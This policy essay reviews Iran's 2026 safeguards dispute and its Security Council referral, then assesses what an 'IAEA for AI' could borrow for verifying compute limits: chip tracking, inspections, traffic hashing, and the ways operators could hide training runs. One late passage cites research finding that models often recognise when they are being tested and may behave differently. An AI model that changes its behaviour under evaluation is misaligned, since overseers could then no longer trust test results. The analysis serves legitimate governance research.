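Iran does not claim to have withdrawn from its safeguards agreement. In a letter of 2 February 2026, it told the Agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that carrying them out would be inconsistent with its essential security. In September its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that safe access to the bombed plants was materially impossible. Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi accused Iran's enemies of attacking the plants, disrupting verification and then using the disruption "as a pretext to issue a resolution", according to Capital FM's *Iran referred to UN Security Council for nuclear non-compliance*.

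The Agency accepts that the situation is unprecedented but maintains that the agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. The text supports this, because a comprehensive safeguards agreement lasts as long as the State is party to the NPT. A State may leave the treaty on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea used that provision. Iran has not, and wants to remain in the treaty while deciding for itself which parts of the verification still apply.

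International law excuses a State from doing what is physically impossible, but only while it remains impossible. That covers the weeks of bombing, when the Agency kept its own inspectors away, and it may also cover a collapsed tunnel. The excuse is much harder to apply to the months since. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four Western powers cited Grossi to the Board in November as saying that no technical reason now prevents access to the damaged plants. The excuse is weakest for the written report on those plants and their material. The safeguards agreement requires Iran to send this report without delay, and writing it does not require an inspector to enter a bombed building.

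Gharibabadi is partly right about the sequence of events. The resolutions adopted since the attacks criticise Iran for a loss of access that began with the attacks. But the non-compliance finding came the day before the attacks began and concerned much older questions, which Iran could have answered in peacetime.

By late November Iran had added a further condition. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the Agency could not demand inspections under threat of attack while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The safeguards agreement does not make access depend on what the Agency says about a war. Grossi has called an attack on any nuclear facility "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo", in a statement published by the IAEA (2026), and when the first attacks began he reminded the Board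 of resolutions that treat such attacks as a violation of international law. He has not condemned the United States and Israel by name in those statements, which is presumably what Eslami wants. The demand is politically understandable, because the Agency is asking Iran to trust it during a war with two IAEA member States, one of them on the Agency's Board.

### Not verified and diverted

The November report's central statement is that the Agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This means only that inspectors have not been able to check, and should not be read as an accusation that Iran has taken the uranium for a bomb.

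Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the Board can act without proof of diversion if it finds that the Agency is unable to verify that no diversion has taken place. The Board made such a finding about Iran in June 2025, alongside its finding of non-compliance. The rule is sensible because a State could otherwise protect itself by keeping inspectors away from the evidence.

The evidence about the uranium since the attacks is inconclusive. The Agency believes that more than 200 kg of the 60% material is still at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Satellite images showed vehicles at the Isfahan tunnels in early 2026, but they could have been there for several reasons. In October, Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged plants, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports. This is some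 evidence against a rush to a bomb, although it does not rule out a new plant elsewhere.

Iran's refusal is also weak evidence, because Iran would have reasons to refuse whether or not it had moved the uranium. If the uranium is still in the tunnels, telling inspectors so could invite another strike. Uncertainty about the stock also gives Iran something to bargain with, and President Masoud Pezeshkian has said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. The Agency cannot verify some declared material in Ukraine either, but nobody draws conclusions from this about Ukraine's intentions, because its government wants the inspectors to come.

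The longer a State goes without inspections, the less it matters whether it has already diverted nuclear material. A government that has not diverted any today can do so next month, and nobody outside would know. Iran has enough uranium enriched to 60% for ten bombs, so a long period without inspections is dangerous even if Iran has so far done nothing with it.

### From the Board to the Security Council

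Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report a suspected breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board can call on the State to remedy the breach, and it "shall report" non-compliance to all member States, the Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also cut off the Agency's technical help. Only the General Conference can suspend the State's privileges as a member, which requires a recommendation from the Board and a two-thirds majority. The Board's own finding and report need only a simple majority of those voting, and no government has a veto. In the Security Council, a binding decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, with no permanent member voting against.

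Despite the word "shall", the Board treats the finding and the report as separate decisions. In Iran's case, it made them 15 months apart. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion piece, counts three times that the Board put off the report. The Board approved the report on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against it.

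The table shows what followed the main referrals. It omits Romania because the country's new government had asked the Agency to investigate the previous government's breach.

| State | Board's finding | Report to the Council | Response of the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | July 1991 | Condemned the breach and demanded full disclosure; sanctions already in force |
| North Korea | April 1993 | April 1993 | Asked it to comply |
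| North Korea | February 2003 | February 2003 | No sanctions until its missile and nuclear tests of 2006 |
| Libya | March 2004 | March 2004, for information | No penalty |
| Iran | September 2005 | February 2006 | Six resolutions by 2010, four of them imposing sanctions |
| Syria | June 2011 | June 2011 | None |
| Iran | June 2025 | September 2026 | Action unlikely |

Only Iran's first referral led to new sanctions because of the safeguards breach itself, and its effect is hard to judge. Iran kept building its enrichment plants under sanctions and had installed about 19,000 centrifuges by the time it agreed to limit them in 2015. American and European restrictions on its oil sales and banks probably did more to bring about that agreement than the Council's own measures. But the Council's resolutions made it easier for other governments to join those restrictions, so the referral also contributed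 to the agreement.

The Security Council has less leverage over Iran after the second referral than it had after the first. Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The old UN sanctions had also returned a year earlier, so the Council had already used its most obvious penalty. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that works on preventing wars, called the resolution "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The resolution did record that most of the Board considered the breach serious, which may help governments justify their own sanctions.

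Censure can also lead a State to restrict the Agency's access. Iran removed cameras when the Board criticised it in 2022, announced a new enrichment plant after the vote of June 2025, and ended the Cairo agreement after the vote that November. Each time the government was retaliating against the Agency, which cannot do its work without access. This is not a reason for the Board to stay silent, because a State could then escape censure by threatening to expel inspectors. By September 2026, though, Iran had little access left to withdraw except the visits to Bushehr.

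As long as Russia and China protect Iran in the Council, the inspectors' return depends on Iran's agreement. Grossi's November report suggested "incremental steps". The most useful first step would be Iran's overdue written report, which would give inspectors Iran's own figures to check later and its account of where the uranium is.

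## What an AI inspectorate could borrow

On 24 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing the risks of artificial intelligence, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Researchers, officials and company heads have often named the IAEA as a model for an "IAEA for AI", an inspectorate that would verify an international agreement limiting or regulating advanced AI. No such inspectorate exists yet, and Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, points out that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work.

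How much such an inspectorate could take from nuclear safeguards depends on what it would have to verify.

### One training run in numbers

Most proposals start from computing power, or "compute". Developers create a large AI model in a training run, during which thousands of specialised chips in a data centre adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, for weeks or months. Runs that use more operations generally produce more capable models. An agreement could therefore limit the number of operations in a run, and the inspectorate would verify that no undeclared run exceeds the limit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described 10²⁶ operations as the standard threshold for extra scrutiny at the time.

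Suppose a developer carries out 10²⁶ operations in 90 days on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip introduced in 2022. At its peak, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Assume that the chips average 40% of this, and that each one draws 1.4 kW including cooling and other overhead:

speed needed = 10²⁶ / (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.29 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

chips = 1.29 × 10¹⁹ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 32,000

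power = 32,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 45 MW

The result only illustrates the size of the target, because the 40% and the 1.4 kW are assumptions and newer chips each do more work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. That estimate rests on a single study, whose software recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better.

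Koopmanschap and Barten also compare eight proposals for AI agreements. Four of them would ban training above a stated limit, and the highest limit is 1,000 times the lowest.

| Limit in operations | H100s for a 90-day run | Power | Above the 10 MW floor | Proposals with this ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 MW | Yes | 2 |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW | Yes | None |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | No | 1 |
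| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 MW | No | 1 |

If the limit on training runs were 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would be looking for a building that satellites can find, but at 10²⁵ or below they would have to rely mainly on chip records and on people. Two of the proposals would also require a license for any chip cluster above a certain speed, about that of 100 H100s in one and 1,000 in the other. This would give inspectors a list of places to watch well before any run reached the limit.

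The next table gives a verdict on each of the main safeguards features for an agreement of this kind.

| Safeguards feature | Verdict for AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate to check completeness | Transfers | The duty does not depend on the technology |
| Supply-chain declarations | Transfer for chips, weak for research | Few firms make the chips, but research needs little equipment |
| Matched trade reports | Need change | Each chip can have a number, but reports must come faster |
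| Tiered short-notice access | Needs change | Buildings stay put, computations do not |
| Managed access | Needs change | The secret is often the thing to be checked |
| Physical traces | Fail | A finished run leaves no particles |
| All-source evaluation | Transfers with stricter rules | Rivals would supply much of the intelligence |
| Standard targets for each country | Need change | A finished model can cross a border in minutes |
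| Lists that are easy to amend | Need change | The IAEA's Board had this power and appears never to have used it |

### Complete declarations and countable chips

The duty to check that a declaration is complete, as well as correct, carries over with the least alteration. An AI agreement should state it outright, since the IAEA did not act on it until after Iraq. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapted an IAEA framework for this purpose. In their version, the inspectorate has to establish four things:

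- the developer did the work it declared;
- that work complies with the rules;
- the declared data centres did no other large-scale work;
- there are no undeclared data centres of significant size.

If all four are true, no large breach is possible. A government that wanted to cheat would pick whichever of the four the inspectors were worst at checking, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check. Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals focus more on data centres already under supervision than on tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. Safeguards had much the same imbalance before 1991.

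Declarations along the supply chain might work better for AI than for nuclear technology. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Belfield reports that each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. An inspectorate could number each chip as it left the factory and track it to a declared data centre. The IAEA cannot do this for centrifuge parts, which ordinary workshops can make.

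The chips already in use are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a world total of 20.2 million advanced AI chips from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them but found the buildings housing only 15% of the total. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number with no known owner at hundreds of thousands to millions, and 320,000 would be enough for ten training runs of the size in the example. Most of these chips probably belong to ordinary businesses. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so inspectors with access to sales records would do much better. But they would face the same difficulty as the IAEA in North Korea and South Africa, where nobody had watched the initial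 stock build up. If the inspectorate tracked all new chips, it would have to search for old ones only once, when the agreement began.

Declaring research is much less promising. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the technical innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took fewer than eight H100s to develop, and Scher considers such small clusters effectively undetectable. The Additional Protocol is also a poor guide here, because it asks States only for "every reasonable effort" to report private research, and private companies do most of the important work in AI. Scher suggests that the organisations most able to break the rules should declare themselves, register their research plans in advance and accept resident auditors. That seems workable for large companies, since Scher puts the number of people who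 matter for frontier research at perhaps tens of thousands, but it would not reach an unknown group with a few chips.

#### Reports from both ends of a sale

Under the protocol, the exporting State reports a sale and the importing State confirms it only if asked. For chips, both should have to report every time, as Goldschmidt has proposed for nuclear equipment. With numbered chips, the accounting is simpler than for plutonium:

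missing chips = (opening stock + arrivals − departures − scrapped) − chips counted

Inspectors count whole chips, so measurement error does not affect the result. If a data centre should have 32,000 chips and has 31,400, 600 are missing and the inspectorate knows their serial numbers.

An AI inspectorate would need shorter deadlines than the protocol's, though. These can give a State almost five months to report a shipment, and a 90-day training run begun on delivery would be over by then. The reports would also have to cover rentals, since a customer can use chips in another country without importing any. Belfield notes that American companies were already supposed to tell their government about large foreign cloud computing jobs in 2024, but later changes in US policy have weakened federal AI rules from that period.

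### Visits, and secrets that inspectors must examine

The protocol's notice periods of 24 hours and two hours would be short enough for counting chips, because nobody can remove 32,000 chips from a data centre overnight. But they are too long for checking what the chips are doing, because an operator can stop a computation in seconds without changing how the building looks.

An AI inspectorate could keep inspectors on site. Scher points to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue more generally that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that is not ready. But inspection is labour-intensive, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as usable today but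 hard to scale up and unable to monitor a site continuously.

The number of sites would be manageable. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide at between 335 and 1,325. That is probably an undercount, and the industry has grown since, but many of those sites do no AI work. By comparison, the IAEA carried out field verification at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) estimates that inspecting large AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear non-proliferation inspections, or less. Stationing inspectors permanently at each site would cost more than occasional visits, so it might make sense to do this only at the largest sites.

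The protocol's compromise on grounds for access would also suit AI. Inspectors could enter any part of a declared data centre without giving cause, but would need a question or an inconsistency to resolve before entering other buildings. For serious suspicions, the Chemical Weapons Convention offers a stronger model than the IAEA's special inspection. Its members can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member State, which has no right to refuse. But as Scher notes, no State has ever used this power, so a stronger right may still go unused, as special inspections mostly have.

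#### Checking a model without seeing it

Managed access would need more rethinking. At the rotor-tube factory, inspectors could count tubes under a cloth because the company's secret was how it made them. In AI, the secret is often what the inspectors have to check. They have to test a model to learn whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, and they may need the code and data to learn how the developer trained it. A thief who copied the model's weights would have most of what the developer had paid for.

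Baker and colleagues describe a possible solution called Confidential Computing, a security feature of some AI chips. The developer and the inspectorate first agree on a test program, which both can read. The developer then supplies its encrypted model, and the inspectorate supplies its encrypted test questions. The chip decrypts them only for that program, so neither side sees the other's material. The program gives a short answer, such as pass or fail, with a digital signature to prove which program ran.

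Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of evaluation with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions, and both sides have to trust a chip that one side's companies may have designed. Until engineers solve these problems, inspectors would probably have to test models in a secure room that both governments had examined, with tight limits on what could leave it.

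A plain compute limit avoids most of this difficulty. Inspectors need to know how many chips a company has, how heavily it used them and for how long. A company can reveal that without showing anyone its model weights.

### Traces made on purpose

Environmental sampling has no real counterpart in AI verification. In South Korea, particles led inspectors to an experiment that had ended 15 years earlier. A training run produces heat, a large electricity bill and a file. The chips are then used for other work, and no laboratory can tell from a swab what they computed. An AI inspectorate that started late might never be able to reconstruct earlier activity.

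The evidence therefore has to be created while the work is going on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes creating it where a data centre connects to the outside world. A device captures all data going in or out, computes a "hash" of it (a short code that changes if the data change at all), and stores each hash with the time. Inspectors can later ask the operator to show that the declared work matches the recorded traffic. If the operator cannot, the declaration is wrong or incomplete. The method covers only data centres that the inspectorate knows about, so it resembles the IAEA's seals and cameras more than its swipes.

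Inspectors could also keep accounts of computation. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating a data centre's total work from sensors such as power meters, and re-running samples of the declared work to see whether the results match. The sum would be:

compute unaccounted for = (chips × average speed × time) − declared operations

If the 32,000 chips in the example ran for 90 days and the operator declared 7 × 10²⁵ operations, 3 × 10²⁵ would need an explanation. Unlike the count of chips, this figure has a measurement error that grows with the size of the site. A data centre with 320,000 chips can do 10²⁷ operations in the same period. If the estimate of average speed is off by 10%, the error is 10²⁶, as much as the whole run that inspectors are looking for. At the largest sites, inspectors would therefore need evidence of what the chips had been computing as well as power readings.

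The closest AI equivalent to finding a particle of uranium enriched above the declared level might be finding a model far better than its declared training could account for. Either would give inspectors a reason to ask for an explanation. Scher includes tests for unexplained gains in capability among 28 possible verification methods. A gain might have an innocent explanation, such as a better algorithm, and these tests don't help with a model that its owner never shows anyone.

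### Intelligence, targets and lists

Because traces are so poor, an AI inspectorate would depend even more than the IAEA does on combining many kinds of information. Three of the six approaches that Baker and colleagues recommend rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services. Governments could start using these three soonest because they need no new technology. Scher recommends searching published research, as the IAEA does, and paying whistleblowers. The US financial regulator's reward programme, which Scher takes as a model, gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards also attract false stories, so inspectors would have to check every piece of information, as the IAEA does.

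An AI inspectorate should not copy the Additional Protocol on interviews, which are not mentioned in the Protocol's list of permitted activities. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview a facility's staff.

Intelligence from member States would cause an AI inspectorate more trouble than it causes the IAEA. The United States has given the IAEA information on States such as Iran and Syria, which could not supply comparable intelligence in return. An AI agreement would matter most for the United States and China, and each would be the main source of accusations against the other. Both would have an incentive to exaggerate, and also to withhold information to protect their sources. Iran's case suggests that it is workable to let an accused State see the substance of the evidence. The agreement would have to include a right to do so from the start, because neither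 government would be likely to accept one in the middle of a dispute.

An AI inspectorate could adapt the IAEA's standard targets by working out how long each country would need to complete a prohibited training run. The example run of 10²⁶ operations takes 90 days with 32,000 H100s, about two and a half years with 3,200, and about 25 years with 320. These would count as near-term, medium-term and long-term paths in the IAEA's scheme, and inspectors could concentrate on the few countries with short paths. Using the same method for every country would also make it easier to answer complaints of bias.

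But these times apply only to a country that trains its own model with its own chips. A country might instead rent chips abroad or obtain a finished model, which, unlike plutonium, can be downloaded. Inspectors would then learn very little from the size of its own chip stock. An inspectorate would have to combine targets for each country with targets for each large company and cloud provider, some of which control more chips than most governments.

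They would also need frequent revision, as would the lists of chips and the compute limit itself. The IAEA is a poor model for this, since it took five years to standardise its path analysis and its Board has apparently never amended the protocol's equipment lists. For AI, it would be safer to have the limit and the lists expire after a year unless the governing body renewed or changed them. That would force a decision. Governments that could not agree might let the rules lapse, so the old values should stay in force for a short period after the expiry date. The lists should also define chips by performance, since product names would be out of date within months.

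### The case against an "IAEA for AI"

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the usual criticisms of modelling an AI inspectorate on the IAEA: the IAEA itself has had trouble with enforcement, software is harder to control than uranium, AI develops faster than institutions can respond, and governments do not agree on the risks.

#### Anyone can copy a model

Any number of people can use the same AI model at once, because a copy works as well as the original, whereas two countries cannot use the same kilogram of plutonium. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian news report on an analysis in Foreign Affairs, gives this as one of the main differences between the two technologies. An inspectorate could therefore verify every training run in the world and still not know who held the resulting models.

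Most verification proposals track chips, which are physical objects that few factories can produce. This covers both training a model and serving it to millions of users, since each takes many chips, but it does not cover a small group running a stolen model on a handful of them. Baker and colleagues leave such use outside their scope, though they admit that it may be dangerous. An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA cannot solve this problem, which depends on how well companies guard their models' weights and whether they publish them.

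#### Companies own the technology

Governments developed nuclear weapons and still control them, but private companies have the best AI systems, the experts and most of the chips. These companies operate across borders and have strong commercial reasons to resist inspection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that industry could capture an AI inspectorate, which would depend on those companies for much of its expertise.

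Governments have regulated private nuclear operators for decades, however, and a treaty can oblige a State to do the same with its AI companies. Belfield expects that regulators could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies. Baker and colleagues suggest a way to judge whether a government is to blame for a company's breach. Host governments would have to report breaches in their territory, which they can usually detect sooner than an international body. Reporting a breach would help to clear the government, while silence would suggest complicity. This is sensible but not conclusive, because a silent government may simply have missed the breach.

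The danger of capture is harder to address. The IAEA can recruit from national laboratories and universities in many countries. Far fewer people understand the most advanced AI systems, and the companies they would inspect can pay them much more than an inspectorate could.

#### The target keeps shrinking

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount required halves every year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, which about 4,000 H100s drawing 5.6 MW could perform in 90 days. The data centre needed would by then be too small for satellites to detect reliably. The IAEA took twice as long, six years, to get from the discovery of Iraq's programme to the Model Additional Protocol.

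The physics of a bomb does not change like this, and a significant quantity of plutonium is still 8 kg. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can hold back a particular AI capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to supervise the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before they spread. Governments could gain more time by restricting chip production or research that needs a lot of computing power, but this would have considerable drawbacks. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion about inspections. They find that tracking new chips and supervising known data centres remain feasible at lower limits, but finding hidden data centres does not.

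Baker also argues from nuclear history that States should set up a limited verification system early and give it powers that it can expand quickly, because the strongest systems all grew out of weaker ones. This advice has aged well, but the IAEA also started with a limited system, and before 1991 it grew used to working within those limits.

#### Compute is a poor measure of danger

Uranium enriched to 90% is always usable in a weapon, but a model trained with 10²⁶ operations may be harmless. Two models trained with the same number of operations can have very different capabilities, and a small model trained on certain biological data may be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements.

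Belfield answers that a compute threshold only decides which models deserve a closer look. Governments can apply it before a run begins, when there is no model to test yet, and it spares small developers. The closer look is itself difficult. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that the IAEA's authority comes from physical measurement. Inspectors can count centrifuges without being able to design one. Tests of an AI model can show that it has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Rost also cites research in which models recognised up to 80% of the time that they were being tested, which may change how they behave.

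This seems to be the strongest objection, and the proposals do not overcome it. Under them, inspectors could verify with fair confidence that a company had declared its large runs and done what it said, but they could be much less sure that the resulting model was safe. An honest inspectorate would report the two findings separately, as the IAEA does with declared material and the broader conclusion.

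#### Agreement and enforcement

Digi24's report also notes that AI has had nothing comparable to Hiroshima to persuade the public that the danger is real. That is true so far, but the bomb did not quickly lead to an effective inspectorate. The IAEA was founded in 1957 and gained most of its tools for looking for undeclared nuclear work only after Iraq. Baker and colleagues think a serious AI accident or attack could similarly bring rival powers together. Even then, governments would need to have done much of the technical work beforehand, because secure chips and monitoring devices take years to develop.

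Enforcement would probably be no easier than it has been with Iran. The United States and China can both veto Security Council resolutions, so referring either of them to the Council would achieve little. Baker and colleagues list other penalties, from sanctions to export controls. Belfield proposes a bargain like the one in the NPT, in which only countries that accept inspection may import advanced chips. This would give the inspectorate leverage over nearly every country, since few can avoid importing them, but the leverage would be weakest over countries that design or manufacture their own.

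For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues recommend a series of steps similar to the IAEA's. The inspectorate would ask for clarification, investigate, demand more intrusive checks and only then call for a temporary shutdown or partial penalties. The IAEA can't order a State to stop its centrifuges while it investigates, but the shutdown is worth adding for AI because a company could finish a disputed training run long before anyone settled the dispute.

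### Oversight in late 2026

Existing oversight is national or depends on the companies' cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test advanced models before release under voluntary agreements. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* reports that a US executive order has also set up voluntary reviews. Rost pointed out in early 2026 that the British institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model, change it or delay its release.

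*We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. Later that month six American technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for outside auditors but has no legal force. An embedded evaluator is in some ways better placed than an IAEA inspector, who usually comes and goes. But the evaluators are there at the company's invitation, and nothing obliges the company to let them stay after an unwelcome finding.

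Outside audits also vary greatly in depth. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a four-level scale of assurance. The highest level includes short-notice inspections, tests on hardware samples and continuous monitoring designed to detect deception. The researchers who devised the scale considered that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

The European Union comes closest to safeguards because it has binding law. Under its AI Act of 2024, a developer must notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can change that threshold without new legislation. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model, if necessary through its source code, when the developer's information is insufficient. The IAEA's ground for a special inspection is similar, and the Commission may prove as reluctant as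 the IAEA to use its power. Rost reports that by early 2025 only three of the 27 member States had designated both of the national authorities the Act requires. The Commission also relies on developers to come forward, and the Act creates no register of chips that it could use to identify those that do not.
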